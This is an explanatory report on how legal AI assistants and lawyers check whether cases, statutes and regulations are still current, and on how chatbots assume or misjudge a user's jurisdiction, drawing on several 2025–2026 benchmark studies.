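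The researchers then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 answered "yes" for 75% of the pairs and wrongly answered "no" for 55 of the 236. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "yes" for 42% and "unknown" for 131. Gemini's pattern is safer for lawyers, because a lawyer who gets "unknown" will check the judgment, while one who gets a wrong "no" may cite the overruled case. The correct answer was always "yes", so the test cannot show how often a model would report an overruling that never happened.

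When the researchers swapped the names and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models were right every time, though they needed only to compare the years.

Results also varied with the age of the opinion. GPT-5 found the overruled case for 82% of the pairs since 1954, but for 35% of the 17 pairs before 1882. The recent figure matters more for someone asking about current law. GPT-5 still missed about one in six of those recent cases, even though these overrulings were the easiest to recognise because the Court had announced them in plain words.

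*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test on 13 newer models, released between February and June 2026. The models had a web search tool and access to CourtListener, and they answered 413 research questions written by American lawyers. In 66 of the questions, the answer depended on whether a rule was still good law. On average, the models answered 28.7% of these fully correctly.

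An answer failed if it missed any one of about nine required points or cited a single invalid link, so a failing answer had not necessarily relied on law that was no longer valid. The models did about as well on these 66 questions as on the rest, which suggests that checking whether a rule still holds is not a particular weakness. They did worse when they had to reconcile multiple or conflicting authorities, getting 20.4% of those questions fully correct. A lawyer faces the same task when a citator lists courts that disagree. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of all the questions, but on only 8.7% without tools.

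### Citator signals inside AI answers

Legal AI products usually leave it to a citator to label cases and show the result beside the answer. Paxton, an AI research assistant for lawyers, puts a badge on a cited case when its citator finds negative or cautionary treatment. In Clio Work, users can open a list of authorities below the answer and select a case to see its full text and citation history, according to Clio. Its citator, Cert, shows a red or orange signal beside the name of a case in search results. vLex's list of treatments for Cert runs from "overrule" to "decline to extend" and omits "distinguish", so lawyers see fewer warnings about cases that are still sound.

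Such a signal can catch an error that the model could not have caught from memory. A model that finished training before June 2026 would have learned *Humphrey's Executor* as a weakened but still valid precedent. If its answer cites the case today, an up-to-date citator can put a red mark beside the name, which alerts even a reader who had not suspected a problem.

The check works only if the citator has recorded the problem. Paxton warns users that a missing badge does not mean it has verified the case as good law. Cert updates its treatments weekly, except for the most important federal rulings, so an answer can rely on a case that a state appeals court rejected a few days earlier. The reader then sees no badge beside the case, just as for a case that every later court has followed. Badges on other cases in the answer may even make this one look safer.

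An assistant may also cite an appeals court decision from the 1990s that rested on *Humphrey's Executor* and has no flag of its own. If the case is among the documents the assistant is given, it is unlikely to detect the problem. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that models tend to accept false legal references that look authoritative, even when these contradict their training, and that larger models do so more. The Overruling Risk icon would help only if the assistant can access it and shows it.

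A signal also describes the case as a whole, so a case with a green signal may not support the specific claim that cites it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models could detect this. He took real citations and replaced either the case or only the page number, then asked 14 model configurations whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught at least 93% of the errors when he substituted an unrelated case. When he changed only the page, they caught between 37% and 61% of the errors in court opinions, because they tended to accept a page on the right topic even if it did not support the claim. A red flag can also concern a different part of the case, and a reader who trusts it will then reject a good answer.

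A citator signal helps only if someone acts on it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The same service included the citator KeyCite. In an earlier evaluation, tools of this type, some with a citator in the same database, gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries.

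Models can also miss when a statute overtakes older cases, a change that a citator may be slow to show. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) includes ten questions on when Indian courts will order someone to carry out a contract, an area of law that Parliament changed in 2018. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, answered seven correctly, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. On older contract doctrine that had not changed, they scored eight to ten out of ten. The wrong answers tended to repeat the reasoning of judgments from before the amendment. The gaps between the three assistants mean little with only ten questions, but the mistake is easy to make because the old judgments are real and may carry no flag.

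## How do lawyers tell whether a statute or regulation is up to date?

The wording of a statute, unlike that of a judgment, often changes after publication. A lawyer reading a statute has to find out whether the text includes every amendment and whether each amendment has taken effect. Publishers help by giving a currency date, the date through which the text is up to date, but the lawyer still has to look for laws passed after that date.

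Legislatures publish new laws in the order they pass them, in collections called session laws. A code arranges the general and permanent ones by subject, as a consolidated text, which is a law printed with its later amendments worked in. Boston College Law Library's *Statutory Research* warns that editors need time to add each new law to a code. Until they do, a reader who looks only at the code sees the old rule. The same problem affects regulations, the detailed rules that agencies make under a statute.

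### Pocket parts and looseleaf pages

Publishers printed changes to a code separately because reprinting the whole code for every change was impractical. Most American sets have pocket parts, which Campbell Law Library describes as paperback pamphlets that fit in the back of each volume. They contain the laws passed since the publisher printed the volume. Publishers usually replace the pocket parts once a year and issue further pamphlets in between, according to Lewis & Clark Law Library.

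Gonzaga Law Library's *Updating the United States Code Service Using Print Resources* (2017) uses a section on federal employees' travel expenses as an example. The newest bound volume dated from 1996. A pocket part from April 2017 added three amendments and covered the laws of the Congress that ended in 2016. A quarterly supplement from July 2017 covered the next Congress up to Public Law 115-30, the thirtieth law of the 115th Congress, and showed no change. The September monthly pamphlet listed an amendment by Public Law 115-34, whose text was in the July pamphlet.

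The amendment dated from 16 May, but a lawyer who stopped at the supplement would have missed it, even though the supplement's cover was dated July. To judge how current a supplement is, a lawyer has to look for the last law it covers.

The same check was much quicker online. In Gonzaga Law Library's *Updating the United States Code Service Using Online Resources*, Westlaw, Bloomberg Law and the official website all listed the May amendment. But parts of a single database could be current to different points. Westlaw's copy of the Code was current through Public Law 115-61, except for the tax title, which was current through 115-64.

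Publishers of looseleaf services instead sold the law in a binder and sent replacement pages when it changed. Slaw's *The Future of Loose Leafs* (2010), an article in a Canadian online legal magazine, traces these services back to at least 1915. They gave lawyers up-to-date consolidated texts long before governments offered them free online. But if a librarian missed a delivery or misfiled a page, an old rule stayed among the current ones. And once the library threw the old pages away, they were "lost to history", as Slaw's *Loose Leaf Legal Publications* (2022) puts it, so lawyers couldn't use the binder to find the rule that applied in a dispute about events from five years earlier.

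### Four official sources

The United States Code contains the general and permanent laws that Congress has passed. The government prints a new edition every six years and a supplement each year in between. The House of Representatives' Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which edits the Code, explains in *About the United States Code and This Website* that printing has to wait until a session of Congress ends, because a law passed at the end may amend the first title. The office updates the online edition throughout the session. In July 2026 that edition was "current through Public Law 119-102 (July 12, 2026)", according to the office's *Currency and Updating*. Each section also has its own currency date, followed by a list of "Pending Updates" if a later law affects it.

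Even a fully updated U.S. Code omits some federal law. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Frequently Asked Questions and Glossary* notes that the Code excludes temporary laws, such as the appropriations acts that fund the government. So a rule that Congress passes for a single year may never appear in the Code.

Federal regulations first appear in the Federal Register, a daily gazette, and then in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). The CFR's official edition comes out once a year in four batches. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, titles 1 to 16 give the rules as of 1 January and titles 42 to 50 as of 1 October. In December 2026, the newest official text of a rule in title 16 is therefore eleven months old. LSU Law Library advises updating it by checking the volume's revision date and then the List of CFR Sections Affected, an official index of later changes.

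Most people use the online edition, the eCFR. The Office of the Federal Register's *How is the eCFR updated?* states that "generally the eCFR is current within two business days". The eCFR is more current than the official legal edition but has lower legal status, and the Office's *Understanding the eCFR* tells researchers to verify what they find against the official edition, the list of changes and the daily Federal Register.

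In the United Kingdom, the National Archives publishes consolidated Acts on legislation.gov.uk. The text of the *Sustainable and Secure Buildings Act 2004* was, according to its notice, "up to date with all changes known to be in force" by 10 August 2026, though further changes might take effect later. If the editors know of a change they have not yet made to the text, they list it above the section it affects.

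That notice covers only changes "known" to the site's editors. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the editors aim to update a text within three months of an amendment taking effect, but they typically need four to eight weeks to list the effects of a new law. During those weeks, a page may show no outstanding changes even though a new law has amended its text. On that timetable, the lists could have missed England's new tenancy rules on 1 May 2026, because the regulations bringing them into force were only about a fortnight old.

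The site's coverage also depends on the type of law. In June 2026 the editors were keeping all Acts up to date, along with regulations made since 2014 in England, Wales and Scotland. They had updated only a selection of older regulations.

EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, publishes consolidated texts that combine a law with its amendments, and puts a disclaimer at the top of each. According to the disclaimer on the toy safety law, *Directive 2009/48/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the text is "meant purely as a documentation tool and has no legal effect". The authentic texts are the original law and its amendments in the EU's Official Journal. Small tags in the consolidated text show which of these documents each passage came from. Codification is different, according to EUR-Lex's *Consolidation*, because the EU adopts the combined text as a new law.

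According to EUR-Lex, the date at the top of an EU text is the day on which the latest amendment in the text starts to apply. It is easy to mistake for the day on which someone last checked the text. The toy safety text is dated 29 August 2026 because its latest amendment starts to apply then, but the EU adopted that amendment seven months earlier, on 28 January. If the EU adopted another amendment in September, the header would keep the old date until the editors produced a new version.

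### What a current text can leave out or include

An up-to-date text may contain rules that are not yet in force. When parts of a new regulation take effect on different dates, the eCFR's editors print the later parts with the rest and add a note at the end of the section. They do the same with some rules that still need approval from the White House budget office. Legislation.gov.uk labels text that is not yet in force "prospective".

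Agencies sometimes delay or withdraw an amendment after publishing it, so the Office of the Federal Register advises readers to check again the day after the amendment is due to take effect.

The eCFR also leaves out regulations that will last less than a year, even while they are in force. It does not link to documents that change a rule's compliance date without changing its text, so a business owner could find the right rule in the eCFR and still get the deadline wrong.

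Courts can also make a printed rule unenforceable. Westlaw and Lexis flag statutes that a court has found unconstitutional or limited, but free codes usually don't. Boston College Law Library therefore tells people who use free codes to search for court decisions on the statute as well.

Codes also still include expired provisions. GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*, a copy of the official edition of the federal tax statute, has a section on extra time after disasters. Below it are a 1999 law about deadlines missed because of the Y2K computer bug and a 2020 presidential order delaying payroll tax on wages paid from September to December of that year. A lawyer would notice the dates and disregard both, but expired provisions have misled an AI tool that surveys state laws.

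### Checking a tax rule against newer laws

Section 7508A, the disaster section, is a good example of how to check a statute, because Congress changed it twice in 2025. In the GovInfo copy, people who live in a disaster area automatically have their tax deadlines extended until 60 days after the disaster began or was officially declared, whichever is later. The list of amendments printed after the text stops at 2021, so the lawyer has to look for newer laws.

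The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Table III Tool* lists acts of Congress with the Code sections they affect. It shows that Public Law 119-29, of 24 July 2025, affected section 7508A. The lawyer then reads that law, Congress's *Filing Relief for Natural Disasters Act* (2025), which replaced "60 days" with "120 days", but only for disasters declared after 24 July 2025.

Suppose a storm that began on 10 July 2025 hit two states, and the president declared a disaster in one on 20 July and in the other on 30 July. The automatic extension ended on 18 September in the first state and on 27 November in the second. A taxpayer in the first state would be wrong to rely on the current text, which says 120 days. The Internal Revenue Service can grant an extension of up to a year, so the lawyer would also check its announcements for each state.

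The new number applies only to later declarations, but the House's editors put that condition in a note below the section. A search system that retrieves only the section would return the number without the condition. The 2025 act also moved the automatic extension from subsection (d) to subsection (e), so anyone who follows an old reference to section 7508A(d) now finds a rule about overpayments.

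The *Disaster Related Extension of Deadlines Act* (2025), Public Law 119-64, followed five months later. It fixed a problem with refunds, which the law limits to tax paid within a set period before the claim. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent office within the IRS, explains that disaster relief had postponed the filing deadline without lengthening that period. People could therefore claim on time and still be denied a refund they were owed.

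The fix applies to refund claims filed after 26 December 2025, so the date that matters for a refund is when the claim was filed. For the automatic extension, it is the date of the disaster declaration. A lawyer advising a family after a flood may need both dates to apply the section correctly.

The July act labeled its definition of a "significant fire" subsection (f), and the December act gave its new rule the same letter, so the section now has two subsections (f). Both appear in PolicyRisk's *Authority to Postpone Certain Deadlines by Reason of Federally Declared Disaster*, an unofficial copy of the House's text. The repeated letter comes from the two acts themselves, not from a copying mistake.

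PolicyRisk's page is marked as last updated on 5 April 2026, but its text of the law is older. The text comes from a House release labelled "119-73not60", meaning it includes laws through Public Law 119-73, of 23 January 2026, except Public Law 119-60. The December act is the newest law in that release to amend section 7508A.

The lawyer still has to check the omitted law and everything passed since January. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *United States Code Classification Tables* list recent laws in the order of the Code sections they change, so the lawyer looks for section 7508A in the tables for 2025 and 2026. For laws too new to be in the tables, the lawyer searches the text of new acts on Congress.gov. A lawyer who starts with the House's online Code can skip most of this work, because that version shows the amended text and lists later changes as pending updates.

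### Finding the law as it stood on an earlier date

Boston College Law Library tells students to ask first whether a change would affect their client at all. If an earlier version governs, the lawyer needs the old text and its validity window. The official sources differ in how far back they go:

| Source | Earlier versions online | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| US Code | One version a year since 1994, and downloadable releases since Public Law 113-21 | A yearly version can miss wording that lasted only a few months |
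| eCFR | Daily versions since January 2017 | Some start dates are slightly wrong |
| legislation.gov.uk | Most Acts since February 1991, or since January 2006 for Northern Ireland's own legislation | Regulations from before 2018 that ministers have fully revoked may have no earlier versions |
| EUR-Lex | All consolidated versions of a law | The versions have no legal effect |

The 1991 date for most UK Acts comes from *Statutes in Force*, an official looseleaf edition that the National Archives used as its starting text. Its editors last revised it on 1 February 1991. The website has kept replaced versions since then, which the binders could not do.

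The Office of the Federal Register's *Reader Aids* describes how to view the eCFR as it stood on a past date, and the GW Law Library points to a tool that uses colour to mark the differences between the versions from any two dates. The eCFR's dates are not always exact. If amendments to the same volume take effect on a Saturday and a Sunday, the editors may give both the later date. When a rule takes effect before it appears in the Federal Register, the eCFR shows the date of publication. If a dispute turns on one of those days, the lawyer has to read the original document.

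Sometimes two versions of a section are in force at the same time. If an amendment changes a UK-wide section only for Wales, legislation.gov.uk keeps the old version for England, Scotland and Northern Ireland and adds a new one for Wales. A search for the latest version would therefore not show which one applies to a tenant in Cardiff. According to the site, its place labels also do not always distinguish where a law is formally part of the legal system from where it applies in practice.

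Germany has no official machine-readable history of its federal laws. The government's free website, Gesetze im Internet, offers the current wording, including in machine-readable files, but not earlier versions. A lawyer who needs the wording from three years ago can use a private database or reconstruct it from the amending acts in the Federal Law Gazette. A retrieval system that uses only the official files has no earlier versions to filter by date.

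### City and county codes

Local law is often harder to check than national law. Many American cities and counties pay a private company, such as CivicPlus (which runs the Municode library) or American Legal Publishing, to maintain their codes. The city clerk sends new ordinances to the company, whose editors add them to the code in batches. An ordinance can take effect before the next batch appears, while the online code still shows the old rule.

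Suppose a city council lowers its cap on rent increases in March, effective immediately, but the publisher of the city's code doesn't update it until September. Tenants who look up the cap in June will find the old one. An AI assistant that searches the web may well find the same page and cite the city's own code for a rule the city has replaced.

A careful lawyer looks for the last ordinance included in a city's code, which publishers usually state near the front or in a note on the website. The lawyer then reads the ordinances the council has passed since then, or asks the clerk for them. The lawyer also has to check state law separately. If a state legislature bans local rent control, the city's rent cap may stay in its code until the council removes it, and the council's ordinances may not mention the ban.

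Britain's published local law has gaps too. According to the FAQ page of legislation.gov.uk, publishers do not normally print local statutory instruments, which are regulations for a particular place. The site began uploading them only recently and does not plan to add the older ones. For matters such as parking, noise and licensing, it directs readers to the local council.

### What a useful currency statement contains

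A general warning that a text may be out of date does little to help a reader check it. FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Legislative Law*, a page from a free commercial code, has a "last updated" date of 1 January 2026 and a warning that it "may not reflect the most recent version of the law". The notice does not include the last New York law that the editors took into account, so a reader cannot tell where to start looking for later ones.

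A more useful statement includes the source, the place, the date of the check and any known pending changes. Suppose a housing association tenant in Leeds with an assured shorthold tenancy asks in December 2026 whether the landlord can still serve a section 21 notice. An assistant could say yes and add: "This applies in England. I checked the Housing Act 1988 on legislation.gov.uk on 5 December 2026. The government plans to end these notices for housing associations in 2027."

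With that statement, a reader in Cardiff can see that the answer is for England, and the tenant in Leeds knows to ask again in 2027. It would help only people who read it and act on it. The statement should also give the date to which the source is up to date, if that is earlier than the date of the check. If the assistant checked the page on 5 December but the editors had updated it only to 10 August, the assistant has confirmed the law only as of 10 August.

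## Whose law do assistants assume, and how well do they know it?

Suppose a tenant in Sydney asks an assistant how long a landlord can keep a deposit after the lease ends. The assistant might answer "21 days", which is the limit in California. Or it might recognise that the question is about New South Wales but misstate that state's tenancy act. These two mistakes need different safeguards.

If an assistant assumes the wrong place, it can ask where the user lives, or begin its answer with "In California" so the tenant can see that it does not apply. Looking up the law would not help by itself, because a search of the California code would confirm the 21 days. If the assistant has the right place but knows too little about its law, it needs the text of the act. Asking for the location would not help, and beginning the answer with "In New South Wales" would only make the wrong answer look more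 trustworthy.

### Sixty questions that name no country

For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". None named a country, statute or agency. The researchers gave every prompt in English and in Chinese to seven models, four developed in the United States and three in China.

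The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. In one version they added none. In another they told the model to be a helpful assistant and answer "directly and concisely". In the last they told it to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded whose rules each one mainly used. Combining the seven models gives these shares:

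| Language and instruction | US rules | Chinese rules | Another place's rules | Several places compared | No particular place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| English, one answer only | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese, none | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

Without an instruction, almost three quarters of the answers to English questions compared several places or stayed general. Telling the models to give one answer tripled the share that used US rules. For Chinese questions, the same instruction barely changed the share that used Chinese rules, but general answers largely replaced comparisons. Asking the models to be helpful and concise made little difference in English, where 25% of answers used US rules. An assistant that has to give one short spoken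 reply is probably closer to the "one answer" condition than a chatbot with room for a comparison.

The language of the question affected which country's rules the models used more than where the developer was based. The Chinese-developed models used US rules for 81% of questions in English when told to give one answer, and the American models for 70%. Across all three conditions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never used US rules for a question in Chinese, and the Chinese model Qwen3-8B never used Chinese rules for a question in English.

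All seven models showed this pattern under every instruction. It remained when Wang and Suresh left out any one model or group of topics, and when they counted only answers that used a single place's rules. They also resampled their models and questions at random 5,000 times to test how much the result depended on their choice of each. The smallest gap between the languages was 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 24.

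The annotator did not know which model had written an answer. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first annotator on 125. Both could see the language of each answer, so their expectations may have influenced some doubtful cases. But most decisions were simple, such as whether an answer mentioned the IRS, the American tax agency.

These checks show that the assumed country is associated with the prompt's language, but they do not show that the language causes the choice. A translated prompt differs in wording as well as language. Companies may also add hidden instructions or adapt answers to a user's region. English training text may mention American institutions more often, and the people who rate answers during training may prefer American answers. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A developer who wants to change the default needs to know which one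 is right, because a hidden instruction is much easier to change than training data.

Some prompts also contain clues to a country, although the researchers tried to remove them. One English prompt mentions "labor unions", which a British writer would call trade unions. The Chinese prompt on administrative appeals uses *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of a procedure in mainland Chinese law. The Chinese prompts are in simplified characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan does not. Clues like these could explain part of the pattern, though most prompts contain no word that points to a country.

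The study also did not measure errors. The prompts had no real user behind them, so nobody can tell whether an American answer was wrong. They were also just phrases, whereas someone with a real problem might ask a question that mentions a currency or a local agency.

### When the language points to the wrong country

A user's language is a poor guide to their location if they live abroad. A Chinese student renting a flat in Manchester may well ask in Chinese about an eviction notice. An assistant that guesses the country from the language would then explain Chinese tenancy law. The student may be less likely than a local to notice that the answer describes procedures that do not exist in England.

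People who live in their home country can have the same problem if other countries share their language. Wang and Suresh cite a report that accountants in Canada had to correct AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

Still, language carries some information about place. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects exam questions from 86 countries in 91 languages. One group covers matters that differ between countries, such as speed limits, voting ages and professional licences. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 76% to 78% of these correctly in the original language, but only 68% to 72% in English translation.

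Translation may have removed a clue to the country. That cannot be the only reason, because the models also scored 6 to 12 points lower on questions about local culture, where the topic already identifies the place. The models may recall local facts more easily in the local language, or the translations may contain mistakes.

The exams also make language look like a more reliable clue to a user's country than it is. A question from a Peruvian exam is in Spanish and about Peru, so the exams don't cover someone who has moved from Peru to Madrid. Wang and Suresh recommend treating language as only a weak signal. Under that approach, an assistant could use language to infer a country but should let the user correct the guess.

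### How often do real questions get an American answer?

In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots and put them to three newer models, with and without web search. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged the answers. An answer failed if the question gave no hint of a country and the answer treated American laws, agencies or dollar amounts as the norm without saying so. For example, one user asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, without mentioning the United States, and the answer listed the IRS and other US agencies.

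About 9% of answers failed without search and 13% with it. Search lowered the failure rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from about 14% to 9%, but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from about 10% to 21%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate without search, at 3% to 5% depending on the type of question, but its rate rose to between 8% and 10% with search.

The researchers tested statistically only whether search reduced the failures, not whether the increases could be chance. Claude's increase looks too large to be chance. Search may have increased failures because English queries that name no place return mostly American pages, but the study did not test this. An assistant should establish which place the question concerns before it searches, because search did not reliably correct a wrong guess.

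The chance that a question about local rules gets an answer based on American law could be much higher than 9%, because that figure covers all the questions. Only 247 of them were about legal matters, and many others, such as one about foods high in protein, have the same answer everywhere. Some of the users were presumably American, though, and for them the default was right.

The label is also hard to apply. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and they agreed less on American bias than on any other category. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.28 at first and 0.40 after discussion. The judging model matched the final human label in 83% of 31 examples. The differences between models are more informative than the exact rates.

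British tests found similar mistakes. The Open University gave chatbots questions of the kind its free law clinic receives. The first answers often relied on American law, often without making this clear. *Can you trust AI?*, a test by the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that AI tools commonly missed differences between parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions. Specifying the country is therefore not always enough, because an assistant told that a tenant is in the UK can still give someone in Cardiff the English rule instead of the Welsh one.

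Some answers assume a place without any sign of it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives an invented example of a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating. The assistant replies that tenants "generally have 30 days" to file a claim, and names no place, statute or court. Wang and Suresh's annotator would probably have recorded this as an answer about no particular place. The WildSEEK judge would probably have passed it, because it mentions nothing American. Both studies can therefore miss a local rule that an assistant presents as universal.

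### The same problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

Naming the place removes the need to guess, but the answer still depends on how well the model knows the law there. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 everyday problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit, split equally among housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. The researchers removed local terms and set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

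The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from late 2024, so the error rates are out of date. Each model had to answer each question, cite the exact provision that supported its answer, and summarise that provision. The researchers ran every question ten times and kept the most frequent response. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the law and labelled all 900 responses.

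| City | Any error | Serious error | Any error on housing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 55% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 79% |

The rates describe the summaries and citations, not the advice itself. In one example, a model correctly said that a California landlord must return a deposit within 21 days, but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1). The lawyers counted this as a minor error. In a serious error, a model cited a New South Wales provision as the source of the power to issue an arrest warrant, when the provision was about offenders applying to the Supreme Court after losing their parole.

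The table also counts responses stating that no written law applied, which the lawyers did not mark as errors. Excluding those 86 responses raises the rates to 50%, 61% and 68% but does not change the order of the cities.

The differences were larger for serious errors. GPT-4o made them in 13% of its Los Angeles responses but 40% of its London ones. A company that tested it only on California law would have greatly underestimated how often it makes serious errors when answering Londoners.

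The models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times, and every summary of it contained at least a minor error. They cited the Fair Work Act, an employment law that applies across Australia, 33 times and made errors in 39% of those summaries. They also had a lower error rate on family law, which is mostly federal in Australia, than on crime and traffic, which are mostly state matters.

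Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about the law of smaller places because fewer web pages discuss it. This could explain why the models made more errors for Sydney than for Los Angeles, since New South Wales has about 8 million people and California about 39 million. It does not explain the errors for London, because England and Wales together have more people than California. The way the law is organised may also matter. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, since California gathers its rules into a few large codes. But they cited only 62 for Sydney and still made more errors there than for London. Both factors may matter, but a comparison of three cities cannot show how much.

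Only 0.5% of the models' responses cited a law that did not exist. A user who checks only that an act is real will therefore miss most of the models' errors, and has to read the provision itself. Looking up the text is also the natural safeguard for an assistant that already knows which place's law applies.

### Newer tests of several legal systems

Newer models do much better on some tests that name the place. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions about the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval afterwards, in California the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany the contract may need a parent's consent before or after the purchase.

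In the easiest task, the model has to give the result for one named place. In another, it has to choose the option that correctly combines the results for all three places. In the hardest, it has to match each place with a conclusion from a list. The wrong options include rules from another country, rules applied too broadly and rules turned into their opposite.

| Model | One named place | Combined answer for three places | Matching each place |
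|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |

The problem in Place Matters may remain despite the near-perfect scores. The questions offered a fixed set of answers, and all three places are large. Yang and colleagues also had legal reviewers check only the questions on which three AI models agreed on the answer and cited suitable law. This filter removed questions that those models found hard, and newer models from the same companies would probably find the rest easy.

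That filter also makes the low matching scores puzzling. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were two of the three models that screened the questions, yet their close successors failed more than half of the matching task. GPT-5.6 matched each place correctly about half the time, hardly more often than it got all three right, so it seems to have missed all three in many questions. Swapping two countries would still have left the third one right. Trouble with the answer format could explain this at least as well as confusion about the law. Claude's 86.9% is easier to interpret, because it shows that a model can do the task and still attach some rules to the wrong place.

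Although most users need the law of only one place, an assistant does something similar to the matching task when it compares several countries instead of guessing which one applies, as the models in Wang and Suresh's test often did for English questions. If it attaches the German rule to California, the answer looks careful but misleads readers in both places. The Tenants' Union of NSW, which advises renters in New South Wales, warns that AI tools may mix the state's tenancy law with rules from elsewhere.

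The models were also much worse at citing the right law than at choosing the right answer. On questions about one named place, GPT-5.6 scored 60 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong citations. Supplying legal texts through a keyword search improved some answers but barely raised the combined score for correct answers with correct sources. The search used the right country's collection, but the model still had to find and use the relevant text.

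Knowledge remains uneven between places, especially in weaker models. The small model Qwen3-8B answered 95% of CrossLex's single-place questions correctly for China but only 57% for Germany. In INCLUDE-2.0, Romanou and colleagues counted the questions about regional facts that 23 models together answered no better than chance, both in English and in the original language. These made up 14% of the total, and among countries with many questions, the share was highest in Ghana and Nigeria. The count excludes questions about local rules, because a model can fail those by assuming the wrong country.

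Tests in smaller jurisdictions are informal but point the same way. Staff at the Residential Tenancies Authority, the tenancy regulator in Queensland, Australia, asked an AI tool which offences could apply to tenants under a named Queensland act, and the tool made up most of the answer (*Be cautious when using AI to understand tenancy law*, 2025). In *Fluent but wrong*, Lalloo put 32 questions about Irish personal injury law to four chatbots and reports mixed results. Neither test can give a reliable error rate, but the Queensland example shows that naming the exact act does not guarantee a correct answer about it.

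### Is a repeated answer more likely to be right?

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so developers can ask it several times and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. In Place Matters, responses repeated word for word in most of the ten runs contained fewer errors than those that appeared only once or twice. The correlation between repetition and error rate was −0.89, where −1 would mean that the error rate fell with every increase in repetition.

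That figure is based on the average error rates of ten groups of responses, sorted by how often they were repeated. It is a much weaker guide to whether any single response is right. The relationship was also weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.60.

Newer models can repeat a wrong answer just as consistently. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked several models each question about legal documents twelve times. When a model gave the same answer every time, that answer was wrong in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

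*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found the same problem with questions from the American law school admission test, which tests reasoning rather than knowledge of law. GPT-5 got 97.4% right on one test, and taking the most common of five answers did not improve its score, because it gave the same wrong answer all five times on the questions it missed. Asking a different company's model may not help either, since *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which confident errors recurred across providers.

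A model can give opposite answers to the same legal question even when it knows the law. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three older models on 500 questions about which side should win a dispute. Claude 3.5 gave opposite answers to 10.6% of them, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis, so some of the disputes may have been close.

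An assistant could still use disagreement as a reason to look up the law before answering, but agreement is a poor reason to skip the lookup. Agreement also doesn't show that the model has assumed the right jurisdiction. A model that always assumes California can tell the tenant in Sydney "21 days" in all ten runs.

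## When should an assistant ask where the user is?

Asking which state the flat is in could keep an assistant from giving the tenant in Sydney the Californian deadline. But asking everyone for a location before every answer would annoy people whose questions have the same answer everywhere, and some would leave. Whether to ask depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do.

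### Four ways to respond

Suppose a user asks in December 2026, "Can my landlord evict me without giving a reason?" The spelling and vocabulary suggest Britain, but the user doesn't say where they live.

The assistant could first ask, "Is the home in England, Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland, and have you received a notice?" The user then gets the law for the right country, but has to write a second message.

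Instead of asking, the assistant could infer the place. If the user has mentioned phoning Rent Smart Wales, the home is almost certainly in Wales. A Cardiff address in the user's profile is weaker evidence, because the user may have moved or be asking for a daughter who rents in Bristol. Inferring the place saves the user a message, but the user can correct a wrong guess only if the assistant shows it.

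The assistant could answer for one place and name it, as in "In England, a private landlord now needs a legal reason to evict a tenant." A tenant in Cardiff who notices "In England" knows to look further, but still has no answer.

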